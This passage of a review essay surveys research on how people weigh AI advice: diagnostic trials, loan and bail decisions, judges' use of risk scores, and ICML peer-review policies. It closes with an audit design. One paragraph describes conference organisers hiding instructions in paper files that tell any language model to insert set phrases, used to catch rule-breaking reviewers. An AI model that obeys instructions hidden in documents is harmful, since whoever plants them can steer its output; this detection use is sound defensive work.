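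Scores also varied more in the group given flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points) than in the error-free group (19.7). Some of this difference is expected because the first group received good advice on some cases and bad advice on others. If these are standard deviations of individual case scores, that mix explains only about a quarter of the extra variance. Uneven reliance could explain the rest, with some physicians accepting a wrong diagnosis that others rejected.

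The trial had no group without AI, which limits what it can establish about automation bias. On the three altered cases, one group saw correct AI advice and the other saw wrong advice. Part of the 23-point difference may therefore come from correct advice helping the first group rather than errors harming the second. A third group working without AI would have shown how much each contributed.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. For all physicians, three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One cue stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and the other showed an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation,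 based on the average rating from three models from different families. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The traffic light encourages people to be careful and also shows them how three other models assessed the case. This may make it look more effective in a trial than it would be in practice. The researchers invented the planted errors, and other models have no particular reason to make the same ones. But language models often share real errors, and the light will often be green when they do. The trial also tested the light and the general warning together, so it is unclear how much the warning contributed.

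### Too little and too much at the same time

Radiologists who underuse AI and physicians who trust it too much need not be different kinds of people, since the radiologists also did badly when the AI was badly wrong. In the 371 readings where the AI's prediction was more than 80 points from the experts' figure, seeing it increased the radiologists' error by 16.8 points. If they had been roughly right beforehand, they moved about a fifth of the way towards the AI's number, close to the 18% by which they closed the gap in general.

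A single modest weight on advice can therefore produce both results. Someone who always moves a fifth of the way toward the advice gains too little when it is good and loses some accuracy whenever it is bad. Researchers who plant errors in the advice measure the loss and call it overreliance, while those who use an accurate AI measure the missed gain and call it underreliance.

Whether people give AI advice too much weight depends on how often the advice is wrong. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who received flawed advice, far more than they had reason to expect from ChatGPT. Following the advice may have been a sensible policy that failed because errors were unusually common in the experiment. The researchers' concern is still fair, because the physicians had just learned to check AI output and had the conventional resources to do it.

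There are probably real differences as well. The radiologists were specialists reading the kind of image they read every day, and the AI gave them only probabilities. The physicians had fictitious cases on paper and received a written recommendation, which can make a wrong diagnosis sound reasonable and may be harder to discount than a number. But the experiments also differ in country, task, model and scoring, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is too early to attribute the gap to any of them.

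### When several AIs agree

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether crowdworkers in Japan would rely on AI more selectively if they could see whether several systems agreed. In the main study, 260 participants each made 50 predictions of one type: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

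Three AIs led to more accurate answers than one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% on income). Five were no better than three. What the AIs agreed on made a much larger difference than how many there were. The table shows what people with three advisers did when their first answer conflicted with the majority:

| Task | Switched, AIs unanimous | Switched, AIs split 2–1 | Kept a correct answer, AIs unanimous | Kept a correct answer, AIs split 2–1 |
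|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

The behavior in the first two columns seems sensible, since unanimous AIs were right more often. The last two columns show its downside. On the income task, people who were right when all three AIs were wrong gave up their answer about four times in five. When one AI dissented, most people who were right kept their answer. The researchers did not choose which cases produced agreement, so some of the contrast may come from the cases themselves. With five AIs, a three-to-two split did not improve accuracy.

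Unanimity among the AIs also affects how alike people's decisions are. If everyone who disagrees with the AIs has the same 84% chance of switching, two of them will end up with the same answer 73% of the time. If the chance of switching is 44%, they will do so 51% of the time, which is close to chance. An office that shows its staff several models will therefore get most of its extra consistency on cases where the models agree. If the models share their errors, staff will sometimes agree on wrong answers.

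The experiment also gives a rare direct measure of how unevenly people rely on AI. With one AI on the income task, participants switched to the AI's answer in 54% of disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30 between participants. In the other conditions, the standard deviation was between 0.22 and 0.30. The earlier worked example assumed 0.3, though the match is only approximate because switching between two answers is not quite the same as moving part of the way towards a number. Chance inflates the measured 0.30, as it did the radiologists' gains, but not by much. Participants seem to have disagreed with the AI on about 15 of the 50 cases each, so chance would explain less than a fifth of the variance.

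### Simpler signals for loan specialists

People can make better use of information when they are given less of it. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 loan specialists each decide on 50 real loan applications after a practice round. The specialists had no AI for ten of the applications. For another ten, they saw an AI's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely the applicant was to repay on time. For the remaining thirty, they learned only whether the estimate was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70.

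| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full estimate | 70% |
| Above or below 30 | 69% |
| Above or below 50 | 74% |
| Above or below 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI's full estimate 82% of the time. The 50 threshold had a 4-point advantage over the full estimate, or 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications people saw. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50 threshold.

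Reporting only whether a score is above 50 works by hiding the cases in which people underreact. Suppose the AI scores an applicant at 60. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the loan should be approved, but a specialist who gives the AI too little weight and dislikes the file will refuse it. "Above 50" groups this applicant with those at 95, so it implies a higher score on average than "60" and moves the specialist further toward approval. The specialist would have approved an applicant at 95 anyway, so the less precise message does not change that decision. The other thresholds did not help because they separate cases at points where the right decision does not change.

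The experiment suited this method unusually well because the AI had seen everything the specialists saw, and their own judgment added nothing to its estimate. Almost anything that made them follow the AI more would therefore have raised accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists knew things the AI did not, so a blunter signal could hide the uncertainty they would use to decide when to trust the clinical history instead.

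Showing specialists only whether the AI's estimate is above or below a threshold also hides most of the AI's inconsistency and leaves the rest in cases near the threshold. With a threshold of 50, specialists get the same message as before if a second run or a new version moves an estimate from 60 to 90, but a move from 51 to 49 reverses the advice they receive.

Unlike the radiologists, the loan specialists differed in ways that Dreyfuss and Hoong could partly predict. Men and women were about equally accurate without AI, but men improved nearly four times as much with it. Specialists with less time in the industry were less accurate alone and gained more from AI. It would be unwise to base policy on these differences yet, because each person made only ten decisions per condition. With half of the sample, a difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points,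 so the difference in improvement between men and women could easily be much smaller in another sample. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict from a statistical model that using past decisions to choose the best signal for each specialist would add 2.5 points of accuracy, and that about 45% of specialists would get a signal other than the 50 threshold.

### Being watched

Employers worried about reliance on AI may start to record it, and recording it can change how much workers rely on AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images with AI recommendations. An HR specialist would review their results, and the best 30% would be offered a second job at double the pay. For some workers, the reviewer would see only their accuracy. Others knew that the reviewer would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI.

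Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for those whose reliance was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They switched less even though everyone knew that the reviewer had been instructed to judge expected accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, and they did not become better at choosing when to switch. Almog told workers that the reviewer knew of their strong record on the platform, but this made no difference.

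Workers seem to have feared mainly that using the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment, and they had some reason to. Almog later had workers rate one another, with pay that depended only on a partner's accuracy. They lowered a partner's rating slightly more for three extra uses of the AI than for one wrong answer.

Image labelling is very different from medicine or law, and in a firm that rewards enthusiasm for AI, people may feel pressure to rely on it more. Colleagues in teams with different attitudes to AI could therefore give the same advice different weights for reasons unrelated to the case. The finding is also a problem for research, because professionals who are told that a study is tracking how often they follow the AI may give its advice less weight than they do in their normal work.

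### What changes with practice

Most experiments last an hour or two, but people at work use the same tool for months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they go along. They distinguish four effects on a given decision:

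- The immediate effect compares someone who sees the AI for the first time with someone who has never had it.
- The habituation effect compares someone who has had it all along with that first-time user.
- The global effect compares someone who has had it all along with someone who has never had it, so it is the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect compares someone who has just lost the AI after using it with someone who never had it.

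For instance, an AI could raise accuracy by 6 points at first, then lose 4 of those points as people stop checking its answers. A short trial would measure the 6-point gain and miss the later drop to 2. If staff had also lost some ability to work without the AI, the skilling effect would be negative, and they would be less accurate during an outage than they were before the AI was introduced.

Many experiments switch the AI on and off for the same person from case to case. This saves money because each person serves as their own comparison, but using the AI may affect how people handle later cases without it. Agarwal and colleagues, who used several such designs, looked for effects of order on the quality of diagnosis and found none. This is reassuring for experiments lasting one or a few sessions, but it doesn't rule out effects over a year of use.

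Trust in an AI can fall quickly and recover slowly. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports experiments in which people bet on whether an AI's answers were right. The researchers inserted between one and nine confidently wrong answers. More of these answers reduced people's bets further, but only up to a point. People later regained some of their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but they kept betting less than before and so earned less.

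As a result, two assessors with the same skill and temperament may follow the AI to different degrees for some time if one sees a glaring error in the first week and the other does not see one until spring. A questionnaire about experience or attitudes would not reveal when each first saw an error, which may partly explain why the radiologists' backgrounds predicted so little.

### Updates that make a better AI less useful

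Learning where an AI makes mistakes is useful only while it keeps making mistakes in the same places. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* with a game in which paid online workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI recommended an answer for each object. Workers who accepted the recommendation earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also work out the answer themselves, which always gave the correct result but earned nothing.

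Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a worwho accepted every recommendation would on average make no money. To earn money, workers had to notice where Marvin failed, which might be only on blue squares. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers updated Marvin to 85% accuracy. For some workers the new version made no new errors (it might now fail only on small blue squares), while for others it failed on objects that the old version got right.

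Workers with the compatible update earned more than they would have without any update. Those with the incompatible update earned less, even though their AI had improved, because they had to relearn where it made mistakes. A worker who knows exactly when to trust the old Marvin accepts 80% of its recommendations, all correct, and averages 3.2 cents a round. In the worst case, the new version's errors all fall among the objects on which the worker trusts it. The same habits then produce correct answers on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%, and average earnings drop to 0.2 cents. A new worker who accepted every recommendation would average 1 cent.

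Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained simple models to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets made every model better at ranking cases by risk, but the compatibility scores were only 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance. Customers who rent a model cannot add this penalty because they don't control its training.

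In an office, an update can therefore increase differences between people as well as shift everyone's answers. It disrupts long-standing users most because they have old habits to unlearn, which new colleagues don't. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) makes a similar point about users who were confident in the old version, and adds that their performance usually recovers as they adjust. Users may not have time to adjust when new versions appear every couple of months, as those of Claude Opus did for much of 2026.

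People often do not notice when a model changes, which slows their adjustment to it. *What Lies Beneath* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025) studied a facial recognition tool that helps people identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. In an online experiment, each participant searched for matches to eight photographs while the software switched between a 2017 model and a 2021 model at random and without notice. Participants found it hard to notice the switches. In a second study, ten regular users of the real website kept a diary for two weeks. They could choose between the two models, but they formed conflicting theories about how the models differed.

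*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse, and in which a simple notice that the model had changed helped repair trust after failures. A notice is easy to send and reaches everyone on the same day, but people would also need examples of cases where the old and new versions disagree to learn which habits to drop.

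### When professionals write the questions themselves

In nearly all of these experiments, the advice came ready-made, but professionals who use a chatbot at work also write the questions.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. The physicians with GPT-4 did not reason significantly better. But GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers wrote, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used only conventional resources.

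Physicians may have lost that advantage because they asked narrow questions and got poor answers, or because they got good answers and set them aside. If the questions were the problem, physicians with the same patient receive different advice, which adds to σₐ², and a shared prompt would make their decisions more consistent. If physicians set good answers aside, the advice may be much the same for everyone and the problem is in *w*, which a shared prompt would not change. Average scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but a record of what each physician typed, received and decided could.

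## Records and surveys of AI advice in courts, workplaces and peer review

Decisions made in experiments usually don't affect anyone else, so records of real decisions are a useful check on how people treat AI advice. The longest run of such records comes from US criminal courts, many of which give judges a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial or how to sentence an offender. Most of these scores come from simple formulas. The widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, adds up points for nine risk factors.

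A formula gives every judge the same score for the same facts, which makes it easier to see differences in how judges treat the score. However, Esthappan (2024) mentions in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* that court officers sometimes adjust the inputs until the score fits their own view of the defendant.

### Judges who follow the same score unevenly

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) examined how often judges released defendants when a risk assessment tool recommended it. Fifteen percent of judges followed these recommendations less than 40% of the time, and 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. If two judges saw similar defendants, and one followed 70% of release recommendations and the other 40%, at least 30 of every 100 people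 recommended for release would get a different decision from the other judge. A judge's area, previous occupation and age predicted some of the variation, but half of it was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judge.

However, the share of recommendations a judge follows does not measure how much weight the judge gives the tool's advice. A judge who released everybody would follow every release recommendation without looking at the score. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports that the city's tool recommended release without bail in 88% of cases from 2021 to 2023, so this judge would match it at least 88% of the time. Anwar and colleagues report that judges who followed recommendations at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at low rates. Differences in leniency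 that existed before the tool could produce the same pattern.

Some of the variation between judges is hard to defend, whatever its cause. The judges who followed the tool least detained many more people than those who followed it most, yet their defendants were no less likely to reoffend. The additional detentions therefore brought no measurable gain in public safety.

### What judges' overrides achieved

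A judge may override a score for a good reason, such as a fact the formula leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) tested whether overrides improved bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there have one legal objective, to release most defendants while limiting misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests).

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 800 of 1,000 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had instead released the 800 with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge who overrides the tool only to release more people will do as well as the algorithm does at the higher rate. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but cases reached the judges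 almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the records of judges with different release rates.

On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's, or about 19 more cases among 800 people released. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin toss. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), gives the number of judges as 62, so only about six did better than the algorithm. These judges may have been better at picking out relevant facts that the algorithm did not have. For instance, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, while the weaker judges more often detained people with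 an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

Counting overrides would not have identified the better judges, because both groups overrode the tool about equally often and for similar-looking defendants. Judges who override equally often can also disagree about which recommendations to override. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the same research, reports that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. If two judges both overrode at these rates but picked their cases independently, they would disagree on 21% of the defendants recommended for release and 50% of those recommended for detention. Real judges probably disagree less than this, since both can see the same aggravating facts, but they could still disagree often about high-risk defendants even with the score.

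The data also contain a clear example of occasion noise. After hearing the case of a person arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, the weaker judges released fewer unrelated defendants. Their release rate fell by about 12 percentage points at most. The stronger judges showed no such drop. The judges still had the same scores as before, so the tool did not protect the weaker ones from the influence of a vivid case.

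Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. In one study, hiring managers who often overrode an algorithm ended up with worse hires. In another, most of doctors' departures from guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and many doctors chose when to depart no better than at random.

### A score is not the same as a recommendation

A policy change in Kentucky's courts makes it possible to study what a recommendation adds to a prediction. Before June 2011, judges could see whether a formula rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new policy then added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, without changing how risk was calculated.

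Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared low- and moderate-risk cases before and after the change, using high-risk cases as a control group. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50%. Part of this rise may have come from the policy's separate requirement that judges consider the risk level, which Albright estimates they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

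A further check used people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges learn nothing new about these defendants from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a crime, the recommendation shifts some of the blame from the judge to whoever designed it.

The reliance weight therefore depends on how the office presents the advice as well as on who receives it. Two offices using the same model may make different decisions if one shows its staff only a probability and the other shows the same probability with a suggested decision. Colleagues can create the same difference among themselves if only some of them ask a chatbot for a suggested decision, which most chatbots will supply.

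### Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia uses a risk score to identify drug and property offenders who might safely receive an alternative to prison or jail. In 2016, 42% of the eligible low-risk offenders received one, and the share varied widely between judges and between judicial circuits. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but also deviated from it in systematic ways. For example, they were lenient towards young defendants, whom the score tends to rate as high risk. The result was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

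Systematic deviations of this kind are not necessarily noise. If every judge made the same allowance for youth, they would all depart from the tool but still agree with one another. Deviations can also be biased. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes research in which judges more often rejected a recommendation of probation when the defendant was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to get probation than similar white offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer. A judge who treats every defendant of one race this way is statistically consistent, so a study that measured only noise would miss the bias.

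In Pennsylvania, few judges use the state's sentencing risk tool. Since 2020, it has calculated a score from 0 to 18 for many offenders awaiting sentence, but judges don't see the score. If the risk is low or high, they see the words "Additional Information", which suggest that they order a background report on the offender. Otherwise they see "NA". Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that they overwhelmingly ignored the tool, with comments such as "useless" and "a non-thing". The state's first analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

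Pruss attributes the non-use more to organisational factors than to distrust of algorithms, since even judges who supported risk assessment in general disliked this tool. Counties had their own long-standing habits about background reports. After years of public criticism, the state had stripped the tool down until it provided very little information, and the tool was poorly communicated to judges. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and they were probably more familiar with the tool than most, so non-use across the state may be even more common.

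One aim was to make counties more alike in how often they order background reports. An audit before the launch predicted that this would happen if every judge followed the tool. In the variance formula, the audit assumed a reliance weight of 1, but the actual weight was close to 0. Reliance was therefore very even, but the tool did not improve consistency.

### Did the tools change how much judges disagree?

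Risk scores can make judges more consistent even when some judges follow them more than others, so the RAND figures do not show that the scores reduce consistency. Suppose that one judge releases 40% of low-risk defendants and another releases 90% before a tool is introduced, and that they release 55% and 92% with it. The tool has narrowed the gap between them from 50 percentage points to 37. A researcher whose records begin after the change will see only a 37-point gap in how often the two judges follow the tool, and might blame the tool for it.

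To find out whether the tool changes how much judges disagree, a researcher has to compare their disagreement before and after courts introduced it, or give judges the tool in randomly chosen cases and compare disagreement with and without it. A researcher who compares periods also has to rule out the effects of other changes, such as a new bail law in the same year.

Researchers studying courts have mostly measured the tools' effect on average outcomes rather than on consistency. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the effects have been modest at most. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with risk assessment, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Their review includes no direct comparison of how much judges disagreed with and without a tool. Nobody seems to have published one for bail or sentencing, although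 the necessary court records probably exist in several states.

The first randomised trial in a real court covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the PSA's recommendations in some of them, and followed those recommendations 70% of the time. But they wrongly released or wrongly detained people at about the same rates whether or not they saw the tool, and Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* that it had little overall effect on their decisions. Most of the 70% must therefore be decisions the judges would have made anyway. This is good evidence against using how often people follow advice to measure its influence. The trial does not show whether the tool made judges more consistent, because the average can stay the same while strict judges become more lenient and lenient ones stricter.

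How researchers assign the tool may also change how judges respond to it, and *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) criticises trials that ignore this. For instance, a judge who gets the score in every second case may treat it differently from one who always has it. Trials that assign the tool to judges rather than to cases avoid this problem but are still rare.

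Lee and colleagues ran a large randomised experiment in college admissions to test what happens when the advice varies. A selective US university gave its admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant. The researchers built two models from the same kinds of information but trained them on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The experiment was ethically acceptable because no applicant was knowingly given a worse model.

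Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the higher of the two scores, even when the models disagreed substantially. Replacing one model with the other would therefore have changed few of this university's decisions, whereas in the South Korean pension experiment, changing the model changed people's choices. The setting explains much of this result, because the score predicted what the same office would have decided in the past and so mostly repeated a judgment the officers were about to make. The officers also had essays and reference letters that the models lacked, and no rule tied any decision to the score. An office that ignores small differences in advice is safe from version drift, but the advice may also do little to make its decisions more consistent.

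People can also be usefully selective about when they follow AI advice. Lee and colleagues describe research on a child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrongly calculated score, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They must therefore have considered more than the score.

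### Cover, caseloads and public scrutiny

Interviews help explain why a judge may rely on a score in the morning and disregard one in the afternoon. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large courts. Hearings typically lasted about five minutes, and some took 30 seconds. Judges had to clear heavy caseloads, protect the public and impose the least restrictive conditions the law allows, and they faced criticism if a released defendant did something terrible.

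They used the scores selectively to manage these pressures, citing a score when it helped to justify a punitive decision. Albright's judges in Kentucky also seem to have wanted protection from criticism, but there the recommendation helped them justify leniency. In both cases, advice had more influence when it helped decision-makers defend themselves against the complaint they feared most.

The variance formula assumes that a person's reliance on the AI is independent of what they or the AI would have chosen. A judge who cites the score only when it supports detention violates that assumption, giving it a high weight in some cases and none in others. The advice can then push decisions in one direction even if its errors are balanced. Two judges who fear different complaints may also disagree more after seeing the same score.

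Official support also affects how much judges use these tools. Esthappan cites earlier work in which Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when officials lost interest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a gradual decline in the score's influence in Virginia and take this as reassurance that judges are not developing automation bias. That conclusion is fair for these tools, but the decline is weaker evidence about chatbots, which write out reasons that a busy person can adopt unchanged.

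Judges may overestimate how closely they follow the tool's recommendations. In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said that they always or often made decisions consistent with those recommendations. In Anwar and colleagues' data, only 22% of judges followed release recommendations more than 70% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the two sources cover different courts and "often" has no fixed meaning.

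### Colleagues with and without a chatbot

Courts usually give every judge the risk score, but colleagues differ first in whether they use a language model at all. If half of the people in a large office use a chatbot, there is about a 50% chance that only one of two randomly chosen colleagues uses it.

Partial adoption can undo much of the benefit of shared advice. In the earlier example of assessors who score a file, the variance of their scores was 100 without AI and fell to 25 when everyone moved halfway towards the same answer. If only half of the team moves halfway and the other half never consults the AI, the variance depends on how far the AI's answer is from the team's unaided average. The variance is 69 if the gap is 10 points. If the gap is 30 points, the variance is 119, so the team is less consistent than it was without AI.

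Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite a study of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's rules. More than half said they had concealed their use and presented AI output as their own work. A manager may therefore not know which employees have broken the rules.

Surveys can measure how often people use AI, but frequency of use is only loosely related to how much AI changes their decisions. A daily user may use it only to fix grammar, while someone who uses it twice a year may adopt its answer on their two hardest cases. Calculating the reliance weight requires the model's answer, what the person would have decided without it, and the final decision, and a survey cannot recover the first two. A survey also cannot show whether two colleagues who both report daily use received the same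 advice.

### Peer review under two policies

Kim and colleagues provide much stronger evidence from scientific peer review, because they used a randomised experiment as well as a survey. The experiment took place at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference with more than 24,000 submitted papers and 17,000 reviewers. A conservative policy banned reviewers from using language models at all. A permissive policy allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

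Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the conservative one. These are the results for the two groups:

| | Conservative policy (1,686 papers) | Permissive policy (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Standard deviation of papers' scores | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Average length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

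The permissive policy made reviews about 7% longer but barely changed the scores. Some papers in the permissive group also had reviewers who were under the ban, which would shrink any measured difference. A second comparison avoids this problem by comparing reviewers of the same paper. The organisers randomly assigned about 1,900 willing reviewers to one policy or the other, and 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group. On these papers, the two groups' scores differed by 0.002 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

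That interval describes the effect of the policy. The effect of using a model could be larger, because many reviewers did not follow their policy. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. If use differed by those 69 percentage points, and the policy affected scores only through use, then using a model could have changed a reviewer's average score by at most about 0.1 points. But software that detects AI-written text classed 48% of reviews from the randomly assigned conservative group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. If use differed by only those 13 points, an effect of half a point in either direction would still fit the results. Such software makes mistakes, and it often flags text that a person wrote and a model only polished, so the largest effect consistent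 with the results is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 points.

The permitted uses were also the ones least likely to affect a score. Guo's audit found large differences between model versions, but in that audit the models wrote the reviews and gave the ratings. The ICML result is reassuring about reviewers who use a model mainly for reading and polishing. It is much weaker evidence about reviewers who let a model judge the paper, and 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported at least one use that the rules did not allow.

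Average scores also don't show whether reviewers agreed more. The spread of papers' scores was almost the same under both policies, which weakly suggests that little changed, but that spread mixes real differences in quality with disagreement between reviewers. A direct test would measure the gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper and compare the typical gap under the permissive policy with that under the ban.

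ICML also tried to catch reviewers who broke the rules, and the results show how far records and surveys can differ. The organisers hid instructions in the files of papers under the conservative policy, telling any language model given the file to include two phrases, picked at random from about 170,000, in its answer. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own had broken the rules.

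Under the ban, the hidden phrases turned up in about 1.5% of reviews, although 22.5% of reviewers who answered the survey admitted using a model. The test cannot detect use by someone who reads a model's summary and then writes the review unaided. Under the permissive policy, where nearly everybody reported using a model, it flagged only 2.9% of reviews. The survey's 1,311 respondents were about 7% of all reviewers, and the organisers excluded those they had already caught. Reviewers who had broken the rule without being caught also had some reason not to reply. The true rate of use under the ban is therefore uncertain and may well be higher than 22.5%.

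Reviewers who broke the rules often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed. Heavy workloads can lead reviewers to paste a paper into an AI model and copy out the reply, which adds a source of disagreement that scoring rules would not remove. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a review for another conference that complained of "white space" where the paper had figures, probably because the model could not read them. A second reviewer whose software could read the figures would have assessed content that the first review missed.

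## Designing a study that separates the sources of variability

Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* reports that a noise audit at one insurance company found a median difference of 55% between underwriters' prices for identical policies and 43% between adjusters' payouts on identical claims. If the staff used an AI model, the same audit would still produce only one figure per task, which would not show whether to train the staff, standardise the prompt or pin the model version. To find out, the organisers have to control which AI answer each person sees.

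### An audit of AI-assisted work

Suppose an insurer wants to audit 24 assessors who score claim files for severity. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit*, which follows an appendix to the 2021 book *Noise*, calls this the most crucial step and says the cases should mimic real work. The insurer draws 60 files at random from last year's claims, because hand-picked difficult files would exaggerate the disagreement.
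2. **Set a standard of accuracy.** A panel of experts scores the files without AI. If the panel used the same model as the assessors, the model's errors would count as correct answers. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a crossover study, used an independent standard set by radiologists.
3. **Generate the AI answers in advance.** The insurer collects eight wordings of the question that its experts accept as equivalent. For each file it picks two of them and runs each twice on a pinned snapshot, which gives four answers per file.
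4. **Assign the files.** Each assessor scores 20 files with AI and 20 different files without it. Half of the assessors start with the AI and half without, so practice and fatigue affect both conditions equally. Every file gets eight assisted scores and eight unaided ones, and two assessors see each AI answer. A few unaided files come round again some weeks later, to measure occasion noise.
5. **Log everything.** The record for each assisted file holds the prompt, the model version, the exact AI answer and the final score. For half of these files, it also holds the score the assessor gave before seeing the answer. Asking for this score every time could make people less willing to move, as probably happened with the prostate scans.
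6. **Repeat with the next version.** The insurer first runs the new version on all 60 files, which takes no staff time. If the answers differ by more than repeat runs do, assessors score files with answers from both versions, randomly mixed over the same weeks.

Managers should not see individual logs, because the freelancers on Upwork relied less on AI when a reviewer could see how often they followed its advice.

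Much of the analysis is simple subtraction. Half the squared difference between two assessors' scores for the same file, averaged over many pairs, estimates the variance in their scores. Suppose this average is 90 for pairs who saw the same AI answer, 105 for pairs who saw different runs of the same prompt and 120 for pairs who saw different prompts. Differences between people then contribute 90, run-to-run variation adds 15 (105 − 90) and prompt wording adds another 15 (120 − 105). The same calculation for unaided pairs gives the baseline.

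A study that gives assessors ready-made answers misses differences in how they would write their own questions. A smaller second stage could let them do this, and the organisers could then run each question several more times. This would show whether assessors reach different decisions because they asked for different things or because they treated similar answers differently. The trial of physicians with GPT-4 did not settle which.

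### Generalizability theory

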